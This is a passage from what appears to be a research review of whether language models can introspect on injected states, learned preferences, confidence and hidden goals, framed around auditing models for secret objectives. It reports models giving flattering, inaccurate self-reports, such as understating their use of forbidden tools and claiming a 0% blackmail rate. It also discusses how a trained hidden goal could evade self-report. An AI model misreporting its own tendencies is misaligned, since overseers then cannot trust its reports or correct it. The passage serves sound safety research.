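A concept pattern makes a model more likely to mention the concept, so it is hard to tell whether the model is reporting the pattern or is just more likely to say the word. Random disturbances avoid this problem because they have no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with two kinds of disturbance. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, while Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation.

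They first found a useful range of strengths for each model. At the bottom of the range, the model could not yet identify which of two sentences they had disturbed. At the top, it could still answer simple questions about the sentences with at least 95% accuracy. For dropout in Qwen3-32B, the range was 18% to 54% of activations.

The researchers then showed each model one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, every model said yes at most 12.6% of the time. In five of the eight models, yes answers became more common as the disturbance got stronger, roughly following the S-shaped curve assumed in the earlier worked example. At the highest strengths tested, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. The disturbances did not produce a similar rise in yes answers to unrelated questions, such as whether the sentence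 was in French.

One of the models, Olmo 3.1 32B, rarely said yes, although it was very good at picking out the disturbed sentence from a pair. Fornasiere and colleagues tested copies from successive stages of its training and found that this pattern appeared after preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This stage made the model more likely to say no whenever the answer was unclear, even to questions such as whether an earlier coin toss had landed on heads, but left it just as sensitive to the disturbance. This is evidence against the idea that safety training had taught it specifically to deny facts about its internal states.

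Asking a model to compare two internal states avoids the problem of a high or low criterion for saying yes. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B which injection was stronger. The model answered correctly up to 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7, and less often when they were 3 and 5. Injections are harder to tell apart when they are closer in strength, like the rods in Williamson's row. When the researchers injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

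Both abilities appeared mostly with injections in the first few layers and fell to chance with injections in late layers. Hahami and colleagues found that the network needs many further layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and that it gradually cancels the disturbance out along the way. A strong state may therefore go unreported because it arises too late. No single critical strength applies to all these experiments. Lindsey multiplied the concept patterns at their original lengths, whereas Hahami and colleagues first scaled every pattern to the same length, so "strength 4" means different things in the two studies.

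### Other explanations for a correct yes

A model can correctly report an injection without detecting it if the injection simply makes it more likely to say yes. When Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B a yes-or-no question about injections, it appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy, after an adjustment for its usual preference for no. But the same injections also pushed it towards yes when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift towards yes in the model's internal scores was 3.19 for the question about injections and 3.22 for the one about breathing. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so a general bias towards yes can explain all of the apparent detection.

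This does not undermine the Claude results in the same way, because Lindsey ran a similar check and found no general shift towards yes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more serious objection. In the usual design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations. A model that detects only that something is unusual will therefore appear to detect the alterations specifically.

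To separate these possibilities, the researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had done fairly well on the original task, with very few false alarms, but they often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers let them answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

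Singh and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone can't establish introspection in their strong sense, which requires a representation of the model's own state. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would be reliable, but like a smoke alarm, it would not be monitoring itself. They don't conclude that models are unable to introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish the two kinds of trial.

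*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly addresses this question. The researchers altered a model's activations and asked it to report the position of the change. They found an internal gate on such reports. When the gate was off, supplying the position information inside the network did not restore the answer. They take this to show that the network processes information about its state and regulates whether to express it, perhaps with anomaly detection as the first stage. The result counts against a direct link from the change to the answer, but it leaves open how much the model represents about its own state.

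For an auditor, the practical side of this dispute matters more than the philosophical side. A mechanism that detects anything unusual could be useful, but it might produce a "yes" because the question was strange rather than because the model has a hidden objective.

### Information that stays inside

A model can also make the opposite error and fail to report information that its network contains. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which their models denied an injection and calculated what the answer would have been at each layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it then fell in the last layers.

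In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured this gap over the course of training. They disturbed OLMo 3 32B's first-layer activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The disturbance was four times the size of a typical activation pattern at that layer. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to answer the same question.

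| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11.1%, so the model could not, early in training, use information that a simple classifier could read almost perfectly. The released model could use most of it, but its accuracy was only 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead. The comparison also favours the classifier, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none.

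The probe was right 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network can't know anything about itself, so a successful probe shows only that the information is there to be used, not that the model knows it and is hiding it. Training may or may not build a process that uses it.

### From an injected concept to a goal

Morales applies signal detection to experiences that vary in intensity, and only tentatively suggests that it might extend to thoughts and desires. Applying it to goals is a further step, because a goal is a lasting disposition rather than a brief artificial state that is present while the model answers, as an injected concept is. A model with a secret loyalty to a government might have no distinctive activity related to that loyalty until the government comes up. If so, even a model that could report all its current activations would not find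 the loyalty by examining them when an auditor asks about hidden objectives.

If models succeed in these experiments by detecting departures from their normal activity, they may be unable to detect a goal that training has made part of that activity. If this inference is right, high detection rates for injected concepts would give little reason to expect a model to report a trained goal.

Some experiments use states that arise without researchers interfering with the model. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) asks models which of their sub-networks, called experts, was most active at a given layer for a given word. For one of the models, there are 256 possible answers. Models can't answer such questions accurately by default, because ordinary training gives them no feedback about these facts, but Geiping found that further training could teach them to. That training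 works because a computer can look up the right answer every time, which nobody can yet do for a goal. Experiments on learned preferences come closer to goals, because those preferences are stored in the model's weights.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion still applies to questions about goals. To interpret a model's answer, an auditor needs to know how often models with a hidden objective answer yes and how often models without one do. Suppose the figures were 20% and 0%, like Lindsey's for injected concepts. A yes would then be conclusive, but if the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden objective, a no would lower her estimate only to about 8%.

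## When a model describes its own tendencies, is it describing itself?

A tendency such as giving in to users who push back is part of a model's weights, whereas an injected concept is gone when the conversation ends. A model could describe such a tendency correctly without knowing anything about itself, because if most AI assistants give in, a model that says it gives in will usually be right. Researchers therefore compare a model's account of itself with both its behaviour and what another model would have said about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, defines the "privileged access hypothesis" as the claim that a model can draw on internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

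### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for privileged access. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second letter of its continuation would be. If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". They checked the answer by having the model continue the sentence in a separate conversation. They also asked whether the model would give an even number or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

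Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. To test whether it used anything beyond those examples, they trained a second model on the same examples and had both predict the first model's behaviour on new sets of questions. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

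The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. Afterwards, its predictions fitted its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old (21.7%), although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates itself by working out what it would write and then reading off the second letter. This would explain why the method failed for longer outputs. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting their own sycophancy, such as whether they would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

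Even when models succeed at predicting themselves, introspection may not be the reason. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training may differ in ways that make one of them better at predicting itself, without any introspection. A model may be better at predicting models that resemble it, and therefore best at predicting itself. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and thinks this is because each has access to its own learned concepts. But he does not take it as evidence that they are aware of how they process information.

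### Naming a preference learned from examples

Describing a general tendency is harder than predicting a single answer. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) credits Jan Betley and colleagues with taking the key step towards the harder task in January 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as choosing risky gambles, and the models could then report that they were risk-seeking. The examples never described the tendency, so the models could not have copied the description from them.

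Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with risky gambles, insecure code and a game in which the model tries to make another player say a secret word. With a very small change to the network, the smallest possible adapter on a single layer, the models described themselves correctly in all answers about risk, 85% of answers about insecure code and 56% to 66% of answers about the secret word. Adding one fixed vector to the activations worked about as well. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither produced much self-description in the other setting.

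A model could produce these results without having found out anything about how it chooses. A vector that makes the idea of risk more active could lead the model both to choose the risky gamble and to answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The report would be true and would share a cause with the choices. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking.

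Accurate numbers are harder to explain in this way. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters with random preferences, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later used with washing machines. One character, Macbeth, was buying a flat, and the models saw 50 of his choices. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, such as ceiling height. The stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before this training, the models' stated weights correlated with the same estimates at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models could not have got their answers from common sense.

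Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result observed in people is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. GPT-4o's correlation for these reports rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because a model's ideas about what Jean Valjean would like probably come from common sense that other models share. The researchers compared the reports before and after training but did not compare them with another model's guesses.

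### A preference the model cannot yet report

OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights, so Plunkett and colleagues could not look inside the model for the cause of its reports. Atkinson and colleagues could do so with Qwen3-32B, the open model that learned its washing-machine preferences well before it could report them. Its choices improved only slightly between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, so stronger preferences are unlikely to explain why its reports became so much more accurate.

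To find out what else had changed, the researchers removed the adapter's added weights layer by layer and noted at which layer the model's choices and reports changed. These changes came five to six layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the other, so the preferences had moved towards the start of the network. Atkinson and colleagues suspect the layers that put a preference into words were there before the training, and can use a preference only if an earlier layer supplies it.

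They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. When they trained all of them, the model learned to choose well but not to report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported its preferences much more accurately. Training only later layers never produced similarly accurate reports, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights.

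The researchers then asked whether they could recognise an accurate reporter without reading its reports. From the single-character adapters trained on top of the two checkpoints, they kept 32 pairs, each for one character, in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of scores. The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions, and about 0 if the scores are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

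These scores only approximate what each part does, so the researchers also tested the parts directly. They ranked an adapter's parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that their reports were grounded, because many of the same parts produced both the choices and the reports.

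An auditor cannot yet use the method to decide whether to trust a particular model, because the two groups' scores overlap. A high score is evidence of accurate reporting, but a low score is only weak evidence against it. Across the 100 characters at checkpoint 1000, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20.

Models don't always show a delay between having a preference and reporting it. In Gemma 4 31B, accurate reports either developed along with good choices or did not develop at all. Qwen3-32B's early reports were much better when it could reason in writing before answering. Perhaps it could work through a few hypothetical choices and infer the preference from them, as people sometimes do.

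### What any assistant would say

Preferences about flats and washing machines are artificial, and developers care more about how a model behaves under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar tested self-reports on nine evaluations of behaviour that nobody had implanted for the study, including discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on graded tests. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each larger model with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

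Each evaluation has several conditions, which for sycophancy are academic subjects. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user insisted on a different one, and asked the model to predict these rates. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a model that always predicts 0% scores zero. The researchers excluded cases where the measured rates were too noisy or too uniform for anyone to predict which would be higher.

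| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, shown the exact test items | 0.35 |
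| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. In another check, Blandfort and Pawar found that each model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Models were also worse than an outsider at using their own records. Given a model's measured rates in other conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 at predicting the remaining rates, while the model itself scored 0.19.

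On some tasks, models differ enough that a self-report could have captured a lot about the individual model. On tasks in which an agent must follow a company's policy, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, though this estimate depends on which models they compared. In general knowledge, there is almost nothing individual to report, because models mostly find the same subjects hard.

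The one difference when models were asked about themselves was that their answers were more favourable. For harmful behaviours, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On knowledge tests, where a high score is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. In one evaluation, which used scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or leak secrets, models almost always predicted a rate of 0% for themselves, even when shown the full scenario.

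This looks like concealment, and Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that makes admissions easier. The model gives only the number of listed behaviours it would engage in, without identifying them. In four evaluations with the six smaller models, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that they still can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

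Larger models' self-reports were not clearly better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they were better by 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible. Where reasoning improved the larger models' predictions about themselves, it improved their predictions about AI agents in general by a similar amount.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in those records, but the fine-tuning changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but this might change the behaviour again. Training on a model's rates for whole conditions also did not help it predict its behaviour on specific items, and training on single prompts did not help it predict general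 tendencies.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had more success by training models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their behaviour. They looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and tested what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that generates random numbers, and told the user that the highest possible result was 9 when it was 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The training improved predictions even for kinds of prompts that it had not covered. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the improvement did not come from the models knowing themselves.

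### Explaining a single answer

Models seem to do better when they explain one specific answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the value of the explanation as

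(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀),

where A₁ is the second model's accuracy with the explanation and A₀ its accuracy without it. A score of 1 would mean that the explanation made perfect prediction possible. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer were less useful, even when those models were more capable.

This is evidence of a self-advantage, but on a different task from Blandfort and Pawar's. The explanation has to cover only a few similar patients, not a rate across many situations. It may also work without the model inspecting its internal states. If a model mentions the patient's age because it treats age as relevant, it will probably treat age as relevant for the next patient too, while another model might have picked something else.

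Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every model that used them to make a prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although an auditor who had read the explanation would have expected it to let the car go straight again.

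### Choices that do not carry over

Researchers could avoid relying on self-description by having a model choose between outcomes and inferring its preferences from the choices. But preferences inferred in one setting may not hold in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences elicited outside a set of games with choices in the final round of those games, when a player no longer has to plan ahead. The two differed most consistently on the model's own payoff. For the other player's payoff and for the environment, the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

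Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models. They had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes for each model. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other.

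Other models judged the writing without seeing the promised outcome. They preferred the version written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models being tested to do their best, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so those models had room to improve. The tested models also wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something clearly harmful. The text about the sponsor therefore affected their writing, but their own rankings of the outcomes made no detectable difference. A goal, as defined at the start, steers choices across many situations, and these rankings don't seem to do that.

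Some preferences do affect what a model works on. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

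The models also had largely similar preferences among types of question, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models. For types of paid work, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6. This similarity would explain why generic answers predict behaviour as well as they do, but such answers can't reveal an aim that only one model has.

### Errors far from any boundary

Williamson's argument explains only small errors. A model that uses a forbidden tool in 42% of cases may be unable to know that its rate is above 41%, because a very similar model would have a rate just below that. The argument does not rule out the model knowing that its rate is well above zero. Yet on PropensityBench, which tempts agents to use forbidden tools, self-reports were too low by 42 percentage points on average.

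The low correlations are also hard to explain as borderline errors. If each prediction equals the true rate plus a random error, the correlation is

r = 1/√(1 + (e/s)²),

where s is the spread of the true rates and e is the spread of the errors. For a correlation of 0.24, the errors would have to vary four times as much as the rates themselves, and for 0.04, about 25 times as much. A margin for error that wide would not separate borderline cases from clear ones, because every case would be borderline. Random errors of this size should also make a model's answers differ from one occasion to the next, but Blandfort and Pawar found that the answers were consistent.

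Several of the other experiments left out borderline cases. Karvonen and colleagues counted a prompt change as affecting behaviour only if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discarded everything in between and still found no privileged access. Zhou and Ackerman likewise compared outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of a ranking, leaving out the middle.

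Atkinson and colleagues found that the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 chose well but tended to report weights that ran opposite to the ones they used. This failure is even less like a borderline error, because a margin for error could make a report less precise but would not reverse it. The researchers have no firm explanation for the reversal. They were also able to improve the 14-billion-parameter model's reports by training different layers, which would not have worked if its preferences had been too close to a boundary to know.

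*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines experiments that force models to choose between two values, which hides how strong a model's preference is. When models could give a neutral answer about their stated values, weak and undecided comparisons dropped out, and the remaining statements agreed much better with the models' forced choices in concrete situations. Some of the apparent conflict between what models say and what they choose therefore comes from comparisons that were close to a tie. However, when models could also stay neutral in the concrete situations, many did so consistently, and the agreement fell to nearly zero or below.

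### Why implanted preferences are easier to report

The successful reports mostly concern narrow preferences that researchers had just trained into a model, while most of the failures concern broad behaviour that nobody had implanted. This contrast is partly due to how researchers measure success. Knowing how AI assistants usually behave doesn't help predict a random preference, so even a moderate correlation between the reported and actual preferences shows that the report depends on something specific to the model. The same knowledge already predicts a good deal of ordinary behaviour, so a self-report has to improve on that prediction to show the same thing.

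Training also gives models a reason to deny that they would lie or break a rule, but they have no reason to deny that Macbeth likes low ceilings. This fits the flattering answers that Blandfort and Pawar found. It is only a partial explanation, because models predicted their own behaviour no better than others did even when the behaviour was as harmless as misreading a function.

A third difference is the scope of the question. Asking how Macbeth weighs ceiling height puts the model in almost the same situation as the one in which it learned to choose, so the preference is likely to be active while it answers. The rate at which a model gives in across many conversations may not be active at any one moment. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a rate exists only as a policy spread through the weights. If so, to report the rate, a model would have to imagine many conversations and count the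 outcomes, or learn the rate as a separate fact.

Narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces. In earlier studies, tools that describe a network's activations in words or as lists of features helped auditors find implanted habits, partly because the habit appeared as a concept unrelated to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools on ordinary behaviour, and none predicted the effect of changing a prompt better than reading the conversation alone. Implanted preferences may be easier for a model to report for the same reason they are easier for an auditor to detect, although these experiments did not test that directly.

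Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching a model the same random preference in two ways, through a few thousand similar examples or through examples scattered across many unrelated tasks. If only the first version could report the preference, the narrow training would explain why. The result would matter for hidden objectives because they can arise in either way. A secret loyalty that someone adds with a short round of fine-tuning resembles Macbeth's preferences in flats. Reward-seeking that grows over a long and varied training run, as it did in o3, is more like the ordinary behaviour that models describe poorly.

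## Can a model know how sure it is, and know that it knows?

When a model denies having a hidden objective, an auditor can ask how sure it is. If models knew how sure they were, an unsure denial would give the auditor reason to look further, even if the denial was false. Confidence is easier to study than goals, because researchers can ask factual questions and count how often a model is right.

### Three kinds of confidence

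A model choosing among four options computes a probability for each. Its answer probability is the probability it gives to the option it picks. Its stated confidence is what it says when someone asks how sure it is. Its choices reveal a third kind of confidence, such as whether it declines to answer when a mistake would have serious consequences. A model might give its chosen option a probability of 0.55, say it is almost certain, and still decline to answer when allowed to.

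Answer probability is hard to interpret when the answer is free text. A model may be certain that the capital of France is Paris but split its probability equally between "Paris" and "It is Paris", so neither gets more than 0.5. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies how to get models to abstain when they are unsure, relies on stated confidence partly for this reason. Scores computed from token probabilities also depend on how researchers combine those probabilities and on the answer's length and wording.

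A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

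Good calibration does not make confidence useful by itself. This model is right 72 times out of 100, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 72% confidence every time, but that confidence would not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Always reporting 72% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while the model that reports 90% or 60% scores 0.62.

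### Do models act on their confidence?

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can judge somewhat reliably whether their own answers are true, as the philosopher Agolli recounts in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026). A model could have this ability and still not use it.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured all three kinds of confidence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. They gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and recorded its answer probabilities, using another 1,000 questions to adjust these probabilities and reduce calibration error. Separately, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the questions with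 a fifth option to abstain and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer.

They described the chance of abstaining with an S-shaped curve. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of the question, it is

P(abstain) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bc))),

where c is the answer probability, and a and b are numbers that the researchers fit to the model's choices. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when c = −a/b. If a were 6 and b were −10, for example, this threshold would be 0.6, and the model would abstain 27% of the time at 0.7 and 73% of the time at 0.5. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect on abstention as the alternatives they tested, such as how easy it would be to retrieve relevant information.

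The researchers altered Gemma's activations to test whether confidence causes the choice. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets differed in confidence but not in accuracy. Adding the average difference in activations made Gemma abstain less often, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more.

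In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict abstention beyond what answer probability alone predicted, even though it was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that the confidence models report is tied more closely to their readiness to commit to an answer than to whether the answer is right. If so, "I'm 90% sure" may be a fairly good report of what the model is disposed to do but a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

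Other evidence is less favourable. According to Agolli, Jiawei Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated confidence did not guide whether they abstained, even when the penalties for mistakes made abstaining the best choice. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering raises the expected score only above 90% confidence, so a model that says it is 60% sure should abstain. This is compatible with the results of Kumaran and colleagues if models abstain more when they are less sure but don't adjust their threshold to the penalty. In the Kumaran experiment, models could apply a threshold stated in their instructions, whereas a model given only a penalty has to work out the threshold itself.

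Models' stated judgements also miss information that their networks contain. Agolli cites Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a classifier to detect a model's mistakes from its activations. The classifier scored 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. These figures come from one model on one set of questions, and the classifiers worked poorly on question sets they weren't trained on.

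This suggests that such results may not carry over to goals. Researchers can measure calibration only when they know the right answers, and for hidden objectives they know them only in model organisms. A model that is well calibrated on trivia could still be badly overconfident about its own goals.

### The edge of being sure

A model's claim to be sure can fail in the same way as its claim to have a goal. Suppose being sure means having an answer probability of at least 0.9. A model is then sure at 0.901 but not at 0.899, though it would tend to say much the same about itself in either case. A model just above 0.9 can therefore be sure without being able to know that it is.

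Merlo's point about precise descriptions applies to confidence too. Kumaran and colleagues offered their models ten confidence levels, each covering a tenth of the scale. With the margin of 0.074 from the earlier worked example, a model could never know which of the eight middle levels was correct. It could know that its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.8 only when the true figure was between 0.674 and 0.726.

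A model's behaviour sometimes changes abruptly at a certain level of confidence. In earlier experiments that Agolli describes, Gemma 3 12B readily changed its answer after contrary advice when its answer probability was below a certain value, but resisted the advice above it. This threshold would help the model know which side it was on only if its self-report changed at the same value.

### Whoever knows, knows that they know

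According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, or is at least in a position to. Immerman, in *Kumārila and knows-knows*, counts Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Spinoza among its supporters. The principle is appealing partly because it sounds incoherent to say that it is raining while refusing to take a stance on whether one knows that it is, as Das and Salow explain in *Transparency and the KK Principle*.

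When a model reports its goal, an auditor may ask, "Do you really know that?" A model that does know its goal is in a position to answer yes if the principle is true, but may have good reason to hesitate if the principle is false.

Williamson's argument about feeling cold also counts against the principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains, because people can gain or lose knowledge gradually. For example, someone walking slowly backwards from a road sign will eventually no longer know what it says. At the last step where she does know, she might believe that she knows. One step further back, she would still be disposed to believe this, but the belief would be false. So at that last step she knows what the sign says without being in a position to know that she knows. A constitutive account like the one proposed for feeling cold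 doesn't avoid this problem, because people can believe they know something when they don't.

Williamson has another argument, in which someone reasons about his own limits. *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* (Cohen, 2023) gives a version with a short-sighted man, Mr Magoo, who looks at an unmarked clock at 12:17. He can see that the minute hand is not at 0. A friend who studies eyesight tells him that his margin for error is one minute, so if he knows that the hand is not at a given minute, it is not at the next minute either. By the KK principle, Magoo knows that he knows the hand is not at 0, so he can conclude that it is not at 1. He applies the principle again and concludes that it is not at 2. After 17 rounds he has ruled out the true time. Williamson blames the KK principle for this absurd result.

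Cohen replies that Magoo can use his friend's information only once, because it is about what Magoo knows from looking, and his conclusion that the hand is not at 1 rests partly on what his friend told him. This reply seems right about Magoo, but it does not help with the road sign, because the woman there never reasons about her margin for error. Cohen also points out that even if all knowledge needs some margin, different kinds may need different margins.

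### Counting the levels

The size of these margins determines how many levels of knowledge a model could have about a goal. In the earlier worked example, the goal counts as present at a strength of 0.5. If the model needs a margin of 0.074 at every level, it knows that it has the goal once the strength reaches 0.574. To know that it knows, it must still know in every case within 0.074 of the actual strength, which requires a strength of 0.648. Level n requires a strength of 0.5 + 0.074n. In the last column of the table, each margin is instead assumed to be half the previous one.

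| Level | Strength needed, equal margins | Strength needed, halving margins |
|---|---|---|
| Has the goal | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1: knows that it has the goal | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| 2: knows that it knows | 0.648 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.630 |
| 4 | 0.796 | 0.639 |
| 5 | 0.870 | 0.643 |
| 6 | 0.944 | 0.646 |
| 7 | out of reach | 0.647 |

If the margins are equal, six levels of knowing require a goal of strength 0.944. A seventh would require 1.018, which is impossible because the scale ends at 1. If each margin is half the one before, the margins total less than 0.148, so a model with a goal of strength 0.648 could know at every level. We can't tell from the arithmetic which assumption is better. Williamson (2013) writes in *Very Improbable Knowing* that there is no obvious non-arbitrary way to relate the margins at different levels.

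An auditor will rarely need more than two levels of knowledge. On either assumption, a model with a goal of strength 0.6 knows that it has the goal but cannot know that it knows. It could correctly answer "yes" when asked whether it has the goal, then hesitate when asked whether it really knows. The hesitation would not show that the "yes" was a guess. However, Agolli cites experiments in which models abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them, which looks more like giving in than like careful thought about levels of knowledge.

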